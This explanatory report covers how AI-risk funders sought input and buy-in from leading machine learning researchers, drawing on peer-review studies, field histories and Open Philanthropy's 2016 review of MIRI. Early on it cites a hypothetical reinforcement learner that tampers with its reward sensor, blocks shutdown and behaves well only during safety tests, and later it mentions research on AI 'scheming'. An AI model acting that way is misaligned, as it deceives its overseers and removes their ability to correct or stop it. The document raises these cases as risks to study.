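# Engaging leading machine learning researchers in AI risk research: why their input matters and how to get it when they are busy

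## How the engagement of leading researchers became a concern

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn patterns from data, whereas older programs followed rules written by a person. Nearly all widely used AI systems, including chatbots, are built with it. In the 2000s a small number of people began to argue that far more capable systems could cause harm on a global scale, and funders and research groups have since spent large sums trying to prevent that. For most of this time, these funders and groups had little contact with the best-known machine learning researchers. They wanted more, partly for the researchers' technical judgement and partly because their involvement would give the subject credibility.

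Risk-focused research is technical research that people choose because it may reduce serious harm from advanced AI, whatever its other uses. Holden Karnofsky gave lay readers an example in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2016 post for the funder Open Philanthropy. Reinforcement learning trains a system to maximise a numerical reward. The laboratory DeepMind built an Atari player this way, with the game score as the reward. A more capable system, working outside a video game, could maximise its reward by altering the sensor that reports it and then preventing anyone from switching the system off or undoing the change. It might pass its safety tests and do this only later, once it had enough real-world data to find the strategy. Designing a learner without this flaw is both a risk-focused problem and an ordinary research problem in machine learning.

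A research agenda lists problems that its authors think people should work on and gives reasons. Agendas on AI risk have differed a good deal. In *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), an overview that the charity evaluator GiveWell wrote for its own planning, two scientific advisers picked topics close to everyday machine learning, such as systems that can tell when their own predictions are unreliable. The agenda of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, leaned more on mathematics, formal logic and formal philosophy. A specialist in neural networks could judge the advisers' list at once but might have little to offer on MIRI's.

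Here, a leading researcher is a machine learning researcher whose judgement influences their peers, such as a well-known professor or a senior scientist at a major laboratory. The term applies regardless of how much the person has thought about risk.

Leading researchers can give input, buy-in or both. Input is information or judgement, whether or not the researcher agrees with the aim. Buy-in is acceptance that the work is worth doing, which a researcher shows by endorsing the work, joining it or letting students join it. For example, a professor gives only input by spending an hour explaining why a proposed problem makes no sense, and only buy-in by signing a public letter without ever looking at the research behind it.

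### Two separate communities

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. According to MIRI, the original goal was to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Yudkowsky came to think such systems were dangerous, and the institute turned to alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. The philosopher Nick Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and in 2014 published *Superintelligence*, the most detailed case for the risk up to then. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the field to these two men, neither of whom came from machine learning, and dates its shift to a technical programme to the 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

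The field was tiny. GiveWell put the yearly budgets of MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute at about $1 million each, and MIRI reported in *An Astounding Year* (2015) that fewer than five people were working full-time on alignment in mid-2014. MIRI published that figure the day before a fundraiser and had reason to stress how far things had come. GiveWell had no such reason, and it also found that researchers with expertise in machine learning had given the subject very little attention.

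Several things kept the two groups apart. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, said in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models at Harvard, compared this attitude to suspicion of someone recruiting for a religion. Karnofsky thought the culture and institutions of machine learning gave researchers little incentive to engage. The problem also belonged to no particular branch of computer science, so researchers could ignore it without neglecting their jobs.

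Outsiders had to guess why the experts were silent, and Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, later decided that he had guessed wrong. *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky, 2016) announced the change, and Open Philanthropy's longer companion document, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, gives the reasoning. From 2007 until about 2012, he treated MIRI's lack of impressive endorsements as the most important fact about it. He assumed that an important topic would have a community of qualified experts. Since those experts did not support MIRI, he thought they probably had strong counterarguments that they were not bothering to state. He thought one such argument might be that future AI could work as a "tool", which supplies answers for a person to act on, rather than as an "agent", which acts on its own towards a goal.

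Evidence against the theory built up slowly. Karnofsky moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked in the field. Their colleagues seemed uninterested in MIRI's topics, or afraid of looking unserious if they discussed them, but did not necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing the risk. When *Superintelligence* came out, he expected machine learning researchers to ignore or pan it, and was surprised when Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, agreed that there was a problem. He saw no researcher use the tool argument. Much of this is his impression from friends and from public reactions to one book, and he presented it as an account of his own thinking.

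### The Puerto Rico conference and the open letter

The Future of Life Institute, a new non-profit under the physicist Max Tegmark, brought the two groups together in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. The programme in the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) shows that the organisers took great care to make the event respectable. Russell, Peter Norvig of Google, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and all three founders of DeepMind sat on the organising committee. The organisers admitted no journalists and promised not to share anyone's statements without permission. Most sessions covered economics, law and the prospects for human-level AI, and each full day included more than two hours for informal talk on the beach. The most contentious subject, whether machines might improve themselves at runaway speed, had one three-hour session. Its speakers included Bostrom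 and Elon Musk, and Yudkowsky sat on the panel with Shane Legg of DeepMind.

MIRI's representative had arrived expecting to argue with sceptics about whether superintelligent machines were a serious risk, but found what MIRI called "a rapidly-formed consensus" that hard problems lay ahead. More than 8,000 people signed the open letter that followed within the year. The signatories listed in the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, three central figures in neural networks. Musk gave $10 million, which paid for a grant competition.

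The letter committed its signatories to little. They agreed that AI was progressing steadily, that its benefits could be enormous, and that research on making it "robust and beneficial" was important and timely. The letter does not mention superintelligence or extinction, and loss of control over advanced systems appears only in an attached list of research priorities, as one topic among many.

Open Philanthropy had paused its own inquiry into AI risk when it heard about the conference, and it sent two people to attend. In GiveWell's *Open Philanthropy Project update*, from early 2015, the staff called the event "a major update" and thought the letter made it fairly clear that many people with relevant expertise saw real risks worth preparing for. By August they were less sure, and wrote in the GiveWell overview that they did not know how far signatories meant to support research on loss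 of control. They argued that this hardly mattered. If the signatories did mean to support it, that was a reason to take the problem more seriously, and if they had instead signed without engaging with the question, it was worrying that the people best placed to examine the risk were not doing so.

The second half of this argument is weaker than the first, because inattention among experts is a good reason to look harder at a question but isn't evidence of how large the risk is. The doubt about the signatures was well founded, since at least one of the most prominent did not amount to buy-in for work on catastrophic risk. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) recalled that he had long minimised the arguments of colleagues who thought they were building something unsafe, until ChatGPT's release in late 2022 made that untenable for him. He had signed the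 letter more than seven years before that.

Karnofsky finally drew a narrower conclusion from the Puerto Rico meeting. He now thought that his old theory, that experts had strong unstated counterarguments, was false, but he did not regard the letter as a clear endorsement of the arguments in *Superintelligence*. This conclusion is more defensible, although it rests partly on reports from a closed meeting that researchers who thought the subject silly had little reason to attend.

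### The 2016 statement of the problem

Karnofsky was writing for Open Philanthropy, which began as a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became an independent organisation in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). On 18 November 2025 it renamed itself Coefficient Giving, explaining that it wanted to advise many donors besides Good Ventures, which it had by then helped to give away over $4 billion (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Earlier documents use the old name.

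Karnofsky announced in the 2016 post that AI risk would get more senior staff time that year than any of the funder's other causes. He also warned that well-meant work could easily do harm, and gave two examples. First, publicity could lead to exaggerated media accounts and premature regulation, and researchers who opposed such regulation might become hostile to any discussion of risk. Second, encouraging particular lines of research without enough input and buy-in from leading researchers could be "not only unproductive but counterproductive", because people might come to take risk-focused research in general less seriously. This second warning is the clearest early statement of the problem of engagement. Karnofsky added that leading researchers have so little spare time that it is hard to get careful advice from them at all.

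Karnofsky did not spell out the mechanism, but one is easy to imagine. A funder without technical depth might pay for work on problems that specialists consider naive. The specialists and their students would then judge the whole subject by that work, and able people would stay away. Karnofsky wrote only that this could happen and gave no example. The warning also combines two needs that a funder may have to meet separately. Input makes it less likely that the chosen problems are naive. Buy-in affects what other researchers think of the people who work on those problems, and even excellent private advice does little to secure it.

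His answer was to be as well connected as possible to both leading researchers and the people who had thought longest about the risks. He wanted technical experts to make the technical judgements, and wrote that Open Philanthropy would have stayed out of the 2015 grant competition if its own non-technical staff had needed to choose the winners. He also wanted outside voices because of the risk of an "echo chamber", in which close advisers and the effective altruism community, a movement concerned with doing the most good per dollar, might be reinforcing the staff's views.

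So the staff went looking for critics. In the two months or so before the post, they asked 35 researchers they did not know well to talk with them, and 25 agreed. Most of the 25 had not spent much time on questions of risk. Most seemed generally supportive, to the extent that they had views, and the staff met fewer strong sceptics than they had expected. But a few high-profile researchers whom the staff suspected of being highly sceptical had declined to talk, so the real number of sceptics may have been closer to what the staff had expected.

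### The position in 2026

Some of the most cited researchers in the field no longer need persuading. In May 2023 Hinton and Bengio signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war, which is far more explicit than anything in the 2015 letter. A funder would have had to persuade Bengio to support such work in 2016, but ten years later he is raising money for it himself. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, philanthropists put $40 million into LawZero, which he set up in Montreal in June 2025 to develop an alternative to the leading companies' models. Craig Scott (2026), in *We need all hands on deck to head off AI risks*, describes Bengio as LawZero's co-president and scientific director.

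In 2015 Dario Amodei was a research scientist at Baidu's Silicon Valley laboratory. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, its own copy of the GiveWell overview, lists him as one of two scientific advisers with whom the staff had many informal conversations about the future of AI. The other was Jacob Steinhardt, then a doctoral student at Stanford. Amodei now runs Anthropic, one of the largest AI companies. He knows far more about advanced systems than he did when he advised Open Philanthropy, but he now also has a commercial interest in them because his company sells them.

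The same goes for much of the field's expertise. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, reported shortly after that funder was renamed that companies, along with non-profits that have more money than university departments, were doing a growing share of safety research. Part of the reason is cost, since training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips. Krueger told Transformer that many researchers feel they must work in industry if they want to work on the best models, although some company employees report having little more access than academics.

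Companies limit what their researchers can say in public. A former OpenAI employee described teams of policy, communications and legal staff searching papers for unflattering implications. Most of their comments were about appearances and few were about rigour. Staff began to avoid projects that they did not expect to get cleared. The former employee also thought that claims about how good AI will be faced a much lower bar than claims about its downsides. This is one anonymous account of one company, but all companies share the incentive behind it.

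Saphra now calls safety a "super, super hot topic" at universities, and applications to MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with mentors in alignment research, have grown about twentyfold in three years. But academic and safety researchers are still partly separate. When Krueger asked safety researchers outside academia why they did not publish in the usual machine learning venues, one common answer was that everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them. Academic specialists in language processing complain that newcomers from the safety community reinvent existing methods. In 2016 the complaint was that mainstream researchers ignored the people who worked on risk, but now some safety researchers also neglect mainstream research.

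Company staff have also become less settled. AFP (2026) reported in September that workers at major AI companies had resigned in recent weeks, warning of threats to human life. In October Bengio urged the researchers he had trained, and those who had trained on his work, to leave the frontier companies if they put safety first. Those who leave become easier for an outside funder to consult, but they lose their inside view of the newest models, which is much of what a funder would ask about.

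## Does the backing of leading researchers affect whether safety research is taken seriously?

Karnofsky's 2016 warning about promoting research without the field's best people depends on three claims: that leading researchers can tell which technical problems are real and which ones someone could make progress on; that students, reviewers and public funders take cues from them; and that a research agenda without their support will therefore attract weak work or hostility. Some of these claims could be true and others false. If leading researchers had poor judgement but wide influence, for example, their public support would be more useful to a funder than their advice.

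### Judging which problems are worth working on

Experts are worse at predicting which research will work than one might expect. For *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) recruited 25 researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language. The researchers saw pairs of competing methods from published papers, such as two ways of tricking a chatbot into ignoring its safety rules, and judged which had performed better on standard tests. Five people with a background in the topic judged each pair, and their majority vote was right on 22 of 45 pairs, no better than chance. Using only the best performer on each topic raised the total to 27, but this overstates their skill because Wen and colleagues picked them by their scores on these same pairs. A language model that the team had trained on the results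 of earlier papers got 29 right. Individual experts agreed with their group's majority 75% of the time, compared with the 69% expected if all five had guessed at random.

This is weaker evidence against expert advice than it looks. Most of the 25 participants were probably not leading researchers. They had written 19 papers on average, and one had written only two. They also spent only about nine minutes on each pair. The task was unusually hard, since both methods in a pair came from a paper. An adviser to a funder more often has to notice that a proposed problem makes no sense, or that another field solved it years ago. That is presumably easier, and the experiment did not test it.

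Experts may disagree about how to rank the problems that survive such a check. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that does research and advocacy on large-scale risks from AI. When he collected comments on a paper that set out safety problems for machine learning researchers, well-informed readers often gave him opposite advice. Some thought certain alignment problems were unimportant, while others thought the same problems were the most critical. Expert advice is probably more useful for weeding out bad problems than for ranking good ones, so a funder shouldn't put much weight on one eminent person's ranking.

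### How an author's standing affects reviewers and readers

There is much stronger evidence that people judge research partly by who is behind it. *Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) used a finance manuscript by two researchers at the same university: Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics with about 54,000 citations, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career research associate with 42. Neither had put the manuscript online, so reviewers could not look up who wrote it. A journal editor invited more than 3,300 people to review it. In the cleanest comparison, the invitation named no author, and reviewers then received the manuscript with Smith's name, Inoua's name or no name on it.

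| Name on the manuscript | Reviewers who recommended rejection | Reviewers who recommended acceptance or minor changes |
|---|---|---|
| Smith | 23% | 59% |
| None | 48% | 24% |
| Inoua | 65% | 10% |

Reviewers who saw Smith's name also rated the findings as newer and the conclusions as better supported, although the text was identical. When the invitation to review named Smith, 38.5% of those who answered agreed, compared with 30.7% when it named nobody. Naming Inoua made no detectable difference to the share who agreed.

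The experiment tested only one manuscript in one field, and Smith and Inoua are themselves among the experiment's authors. A Nobel laureate is also an extreme case, although Hinton has since won a Nobel Prize too. Still, the effect is very large, and it is hard to explain all of it as sensible inference from Smith's record, because that record is no reason to judge the same conclusions better supported.

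Studies of computing conferences have found the same tendency, but weaker. In a randomised trial at a data mining conference in 2017, reviewers who could see names favoured famous authors and top institutions, though *The role of author identities in peer review* points to published doubts about the trial's design. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine learning conferences, began hiding authors' names from reviewers in 2018. Sun, Danfa and Teplitskiy (2021), in *Does double-blind peer review reduce bias?*, found that after the change, scores fell for the third of papers with the most-cited authors and did not clearly change for the rest. Acceptances hardly changed, probably because most of the famous authors' papers were good enough to get in anyway. Reviewers also disagreed more once names were hidden, which suggests that seeing a well-known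 name had made them more likely to agree.

Hiding names doesn't remove the effect completely, because many authors post their papers online before the decision. *Bias at the Borderline* (Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki, 2026) examined about 10,400 ICLR submissions whose scores left the decision to a senior organiser. At equal scores, the organisers accepted papers with no author from a top-25 computer science institution 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points less often. The gap was 3.4 points where an early online version had revealed the authors, and 0.2 points elsewhere. If the organisers had held less prestigious authors to a higher standard, the papers they accepted from those authors should have done better afterwards, for instance in citations, but the study found no sign of that. The organisers may have used prestige as a fairly accurate guide to quality, though hiding names is meant to prevent that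 too.

People who are not leading researchers can also draw attention to a paper. Weissburg, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, studied two people with large followings on the social network X who regularly share new machine learning papers. The study matched each shared paper to a similar one by year, venue, topic and the authors' prominence. Papers shared by one of the two had a median of 24 citations, against 14 for the matched papers. For the other, the medians were 31 and 12. Reviewers had scored the shared and matched papers about equally where scores were available. The two curators may just be good at spotting papers that people will cite. But if even part of the difference is due to the sharing, someone who wants machine learning researchers to read a safety paper has options besides a famous professor's backing.

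These studies all concern individual papers, and none of them measured the behaviour of students or public funders. A leading researcher's endorsement of a whole subject also differs from a name on a manuscript. Some anecdotal evidence suggests that the lack of such endorsements counted against AI risk. In a New York Times debate quoted in jbkjr's *The Need for ML Safety Researchers*, Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, said that the people who worried about superintelligence were philosophers, social scientists and writers. Among AI scientists, he said, it was "very much a fringe argument". Karnofsky had reasoned in much the same way until about 2012.

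### The 2023 statement on extinction risk

This became hard to say after May 2023, when Hinton and Bengio signed a one-sentence statement organised by the Center for AI Safety. The center verified the signatories by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*. The statement's aim was modest. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) reported that, according to the preamble, people could find it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and the statement was meant to open up discussion.

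The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #9*, published shortly afterwards, reported some early signs of success. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, shared the statement and replied that the government was "looking very carefully at this". In the United States, a national research plan called for work on existential risk, only months after the White House press secretary had laughed at the idea of extinction from AI. The Center was describing the reception of its own project, and the American example is weak because governments take months to write such plans, so the statement can hardly have prompted the passage. Sunak was responding directly to the statement, but his reply committed him to nothing.

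In a later comment on *Statement on AI extinction signed by AGI labs top academics*, an online post about the statement, someone who gives talks to charities, business leaders and officials says they almost always show a slide with the statement's full text and some of the signatories. The commenter thinks ChatGPT made it acceptable to say that AI could become very capable, and the statement made it acceptable to talk about extinction risk.

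That is one advocate's impression, but it is plausible that the signatures let speakers raise the subject without first having to show that serious people worry about it. It is impossible to say how much of this was due to Hinton and Bengio, because heads of AI companies signed too, and DW's headline was about them. ChatGPT had also come out only six months earlier and would have changed the conversation anyway. The statement probably made extinction risk easier to discuss, but this evidence doesn't show whether it made any reviewer or student think better of a particular piece of safety research.

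### Cryonics and molecular nanotechnology

The claim that specialists will turn against a field that grows without them rests mainly on history. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017), Luke Muehlhauser looked for precedents, choosing cases partly because they resembled AI risk research as the funder saw it in mid-2016. Two of them had gone badly. Cryonics preserves people at very low temperatures when medicine can no longer keep them alive, in the hope that later doctors can revive them. Companies had preserved only about 250 people since the 1960s. Advocates of molecular nanotechnology, a proposal for tiny machines that would build objects by placing atoms precisely, had been promoting it since the mid-1980s without attracting much money or scientific interest.

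In both cases the advocates wrote for the general public before they had done much technical work, and they got a lot of press. Many scientists in the neighbouring fields, cryobiology (the study of living tissue at low temperatures) and chemistry, resented seeing ideas with no compelling science behind them get more attention than their own work. Some also suspected, wrongly, that the publicity was bringing in large sums of money. The advocates made things worse by writing dismissively about these fields, which would have been their most natural sources of recruits and grants.

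The established scientists then shut the cryonicists out. According to one history, cryobiologists repeatedly called cryonicists frauds until the cryonicists threatened to sue. The cryobiologists changed the bylaws of their professional societies to keep cryonicists from joining, and passed over existing members with links to cryonics for promotion or asked them to resign. They threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels, so cryonicists had to build their own. They also urged California's board of funeral directors and embalmers to investigate the cryonics organisations and close them down. A cryonicist wrote this history, and Muehlhauser warned that it might be biased.

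Muehlhauser wrote that when President George W. Bush created the National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2003, its funding largely excluded Eric Drexler, the founder of molecular nanotechnology, and favoured more feasible work in chemistry and materials science. But the White House's *National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2000) shows that President Clinton had announced the programme in January 2000, with a request to raise federal spending on nanotechnology by $227 million, or 84%. The law described in the White House's *President Bush Signs Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003) gave the existing programme a statutory basis. Muehlhauser's date has some support, because the programme's own website treats that law as its official creation. The 2000 request implies that the government was already spending about $270 million a year on nanotechnology before the programme began, so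 mainstream researchers had substantial public money well before Drexler, in Muehlhauser's account, lost out.

Muehlhauser was very unsure whether the quarrels had much effect on either field. Perhaps nobody can revive a frozen person or build an assembler, which alone would explain the slow growth. It could also explain the hostility, since scientists tend to be hostile to claims they think are false. He researched these two histories more quickly than his work on bioethics and said they were more likely to contain mistakes.

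A broader comparison suggests the same conclusion but has similar problems. Ben Snodin and Megan Kinniment looked at ten academic fields that each aimed to develop a technology, including fusion power, quantum computing and RNA vaccines. They recorded which of 29 factors that might help a field grow were present in each year of its history. Eight of the ten fields had become self-sustaining, meaning that they no longer depended on a particular small group of people or funders. The other two were atomically precise manufacturing, a later name for Drexler's idea, and a programme to reverse ageing. Both lacked early prototypes and faced opposition from mainstream scientists, whereas all eight successful fields had prototypes and no such opposition when they became established. Most of the eight became self-sustaining without a prestigious advocate.

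This comparison adds only one failure to Muehlhauser's two, because nanotechnology appears in both. Snodin also thought that he and Kinniment might have picked unusually ambitious and controversial failures, since they knew of them through the effective altruism and futurist communities. Even so, the finding about advocates suggests that a funder may need to avoid antagonizing leading researchers more than it needs to win their support, which is also much harder. The funder can pay for technical work before seeking publicity and ask its grantees not to disparage researchers in neighbouring fields.

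### Bioethics and when buy-in is needed

Bioethics succeeded although many doctors disliked it. Until the 1960s, American doctors were the accepted authorities on medical ethics. Heart transplants and research scandals then raised questions that the profession mostly regarded as a distraction from practising medicine, but that theologians, philosophers and lawyers began to study full-time. When government commissions and courts needed experts in the 1970s and 1980s, these scholars, unlike doctors, were ready. In a 1972 survey, none of the 94 medical schools that replied required a course in medical ethics. By 1984, 84% of schools did, and the available textbooks were by bioethicists. Muehlhauser estimated that foundations and other early funders had spent only $10 million to $20 million on the field by the end of the 1970s.

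Not all of the medical profession was opposed. A few leading medical scientists had raised concerns of their own at conferences in the 1960s, which must have given the subject some respectability. But the organised American medical profession did not get involved. The historian Robert Baker, Muehlhauser's source for this explanation, contrasts this with Britain and the Netherlands, where medical societies had kept their authority over ethics and bioethicists had much less influence. The Dutch medical association, for instance, negotiated rules on euthanasia with the legal authorities without involving bioethicists in any major decision.

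Specialists' support matters most when they have to carry out the work or adopt its results. American bioethicists managed without doctors' approval because they could write the arguments and guidelines themselves, and because legislators, judges and hospital administrators needed answers and had the power to impose them. Work on AI policy can meet both conditions. Technical safety research usually meets neither, because machine learning researchers have the skills to do it and would have to build the results into their systems. A funder can publish a policy report even if every machine learning professor dislikes it, but it can't staff a technical research programme with people who think the programme is silly.

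Leading researchers' backing also matters more once a subject has its own specialists. In 2015 the risks of advanced AI were much like American medical ethics in the mid-1960s, a subject that the obvious experts had not taken up. Companies and universities now have their own safety researchers. A new organisation that ignores them is in roughly the position of a Dutch bioethicist, entering a subject that already has established experts.

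### The interests of leading researchers

The history of bioethics also shows why a funder should not simply defer to experts. In 1968 Senator Walter Mondale proposed a commission to study the ethics of new medical technology. Christiaan Barnard, who had just performed the first human heart transplant, told the senators that they were "seeing ghosts where there are no ghosts" and that a commission would insult their doctors. Other eminent surgeons agreed. They knew more about transplants than anyone else, but outside scrutiny would also have slowed their own work.

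Leading machine learning researchers have a stake in the growth of their field, which provides their salaries, grants and students, and sometimes shares in AI companies. This is a good reason to discount their reassurances about how dangerous the field is. It is a much weaker reason to discount their views on whether a particular technique would work, because they have little to gain from being wrong about that. Their stake also makes their warnings more credible, which is probably part of why the signatures of Hinton and Bengio were so influential.

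Now that safety research has money, researchers can also be enthusiastic about it out of self-interest. One example is mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out which computations inside a model produce its behaviour. In a 2024 paper quoted by Transformer, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe explained why academics in language processing had taken it up: "Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." A professor may join a well-funded programme because they believe in it or just because they have students to pay.

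Another worry is that deference to leading researchers shuts out unfashionable ideas, though evidence from peer review gives this only limited support. *Is novel research worth doing?*, a study of 49 journals, found no strong connection between a paper's novelty and reviewers' recommendations. But journal data leave out ideas that were never submitted, such as one a student dropped because a famous supervisor thought it foolish. A researcher's reputation can also protect unusual work. Sun and colleagues suggested that hiding authors' names might make reviewers harsher on novel papers, because well-known authors can no longer use their reputations to get risky ideas accepted. If so, a leading researcher's support helps most when most of the field dislikes an idea, as it did AI risk in 2015.

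### Insularity

AI safety has built its own funders, training programmes and places to publish, and the publication Transformer argues that its ideas now get too little outside scrutiny. Coefficient Giving alone has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on advanced AI. Many researchers, company staff and grantmakers in the San Francisco Bay Area are friends, housemates or partners. Much of the discussion takes place on LessWrong, an online forum of the rationalist community, and on its more selective offshoot, the Alignment Forum, where even professional alignment researchers must earn the trust of existing members to join. David Krueger has written that unsupported claims on LessWrong lead some established academics to conclude that its users are overconfident beginners.

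Insularity can also make results less reliable. In 2025, researchers compared studies of "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues aims of its own, with attempts fifty years earlier to teach apes language. They pointed out that most papers reporting such behaviour came from a small, overlapping set of authors who already expected very powerful AI soon. People in that position may read too much into ambiguous results. The critics took the risk seriously and wanted better evidence for it.

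The separation also has advantages. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which he considers a very long time in AI. Peer review in computer science is unpaid and often poor, and overworked reviewers increasingly use ChatGPT to write their reviews. Safety researchers who returned to the usual venues would get some outside criticism, but it might not be good.

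Involving leading researchers would not by itself make the field less insular either. Hendrycks has called the recent surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability "misguided", and blames the opinions of Anthropic's leadership and the grantmakers around it. He has his own research priorities, so others may well disagree about the merits. But if he is right about the cause, people with high standing started the trend and others followed, as we would expect from the experiments on peer review. A funder that wants scrutiny should look for prominent researchers who disagree with one another, preferably including some who don't depend on its money.

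Hendrycks wants more than a third of machine learning researchers to work on safety, and he doesn't think philosophical arguments about alignment will persuade them. He plans to offer them interesting problems and make work on safer systems prestigious. In the paper on safety problems, he and his co-authors avoided the term "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) because they thought it would alienate readers, and they only hinted at existential risk. He also told the alignment community to stop being territorial and to welcome excellent researchers who have no interest in effective altruism or internet forums.

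This strategy fits the historical cases well, because it puts technical work first and treats the neighbouring field with respect, whereas the advocates of cryonics and nanotechnology did the reverse. But Hendrycks proposed it without testing whether it works better than open argument. Researchers who take up a problem because it is interesting will tend to work on the version that is most interesting or easiest to publish. If nobody has told them about the catastrophe the work is meant to prevent, they can't notice when their research stops helping to prevent it. Hendrycks was not as cautious with every audience. His organisation's 2023 statement, which was meant for politicians and the public as much as for researchers, has the word "extinction" in its only sentence.

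## Deciding which questions to put to which experts

A funder that has an hour with a leading researcher can waste most of it by asking whether a piece of safety research is "any good". The researcher could take this to mean any of four things: whether the work is technically good, whether anyone can make progress on the problem, whether solving it would reduce the risk from advanced AI, or how large that risk is. An expert on one of these questions may know no more than the funder about the others.

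| Question | Who can answer it | What they need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Is the work technically good? | A specialist in the same subfield | The paper and earlier work on its topic |
| Is the problem tractable? | Specialists who have worked on similar problems | Which approaches people have tried, and why they failed |
| Would a solution reduce the risk? | People who know both machine learning and the arguments about risk | Why the authors chose the problem, and how developers are likely to build advanced AI |
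| How large is the risk? | No single profession | How fast AI is improving, and how companies, governments and criminals are likely to behave |

Technical quality is usually the easiest to check, because a specialist can judge it from the paper and the earlier literature. Tractability is harder to judge, since even specialists forecast research badly, as Wen and colleagues found. Judging relevance to the risk takes a lot of background knowledge. Machine learning researchers can also help estimate the size of the risk, for instance by judging what systems may be able to do in a few years, but they have no special insight into how carefully companies will test those systems.

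People can easily let their answer to one question sway their answer to another. A specialist who finds a proof trivial may conclude that the whole research programme is pointless, and a funder who thinks the risk is enormous may be too easily pleased with any work that claims to address it.

### Open Philanthropy's 2016 review of MIRI

Open Philanthropy tried to keep these questions apart in 2016, when deciding how much to give MIRI. MIRI's work often did not fit any academic subfield, so few people clearly had the right background to judge it. The staff asked MIRI to choose five particularly noteworthy papers or results from the previous 18 months. All five belonged to Agent Foundations, MIRI's theoretical programme on how an AI system should reason.

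Four of them concerned logical uncertainty. Ordinary probability theory gives the statement "the googolth digit of pi is 7" a probability of either 0 or 1, because the answer follows from the definition of pi. But nobody knows that digit, and a sensible reasoner would say about 1 in 10. MIRI's probability paper gave a method for assigning such numbers so that they respect the logical relations between statements. Its delay paper gave a method for predicting the results of computations when the answers arrive after increasingly long delays. The other two were an unfinished draft on approximate answers to hard problems and an unpublished result called logical induction, which grew out of attempts to combine the probability and delay papers. The remaining item, the self-checking paper, was about software that reasons about programs like itself, as a program would have to do to check a new version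 of itself before installing it.

Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation, explained who would judge what in an email to MIRI's director, Nate Soares, which Soares (2016) reprinted in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*. External reviewers with expertise in computer science would judge the arguments, the novelty and difficulty of the results, and how much the results added to the understanding of reasoning with limited computing power. Beckstead did not want these reviewers to say whether the work would reduce AI risk. He put that question to the funder's four technical advisers, researchers whom it consulted repeatedly about what to fund: Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. The advisers would also judge how far the results advanced MIRI's agenda, leaving aside whether the agenda was good.

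Daniel Dewey, the programme officer for AI risk, separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda and how it might make AI safer. Then the staff and advisers met for a day to compare impressions. Nobody assessed how large the risk was, because the funder had already made AI one of its priorities.

### Counting the reviews

In its published account, Open Philanthropy wrote that it had commissioned eight external reviewers, seven computer science professors and one graduate student, but it described only seven external reviews: one of the self-checking paper, for which it had trouble finding anyone qualified, and two each of the probability paper, the delay paper and the unfinished draft. Logical induction had no external review because MIRI had not written it up and wanted to keep it confidential. The eighth reviewer may have written a review jointly with another reviewer or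 dropped out.

Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains nine reviews, five external and four by advisers. These numbers fit the account. The staff published reviews only of the three finished papers, which explains the two missing external reviews. Two advisers reviewed each paper, so there should have been six adviser reviews, but one of the four advisers did not give permission to publish and presumably wrote the missing two.

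Outsiders therefore can't check some of the most interesting opinions. The staff described the reviews of the unfinished draft as "very mixed", but none is public. Dewey's and Christiano's reviews of logical induction, which MIRI considered more impressive than its older work, aren't public either.

### The verdicts on quality and relevance

Overall, the reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The advisers helped the staff estimate that the five results were roughly what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision. They thought a supervised student would be substantially more productive.

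The two external reviewers of the delay paper disagreed about how hard its main results were to derive. One thought a competent graduate student could do it in a day or two. The other thought a junior professor or postdoctoral researcher who already knew the area would need a couple of weeks, and another month or two to write a correct proof. One believed that no earlier paper had considered unlimited delays, while the other named earlier work that allowed for them. Only one identified specific gaps in the central proof, but that reviewer expected that MIRI could repair them.

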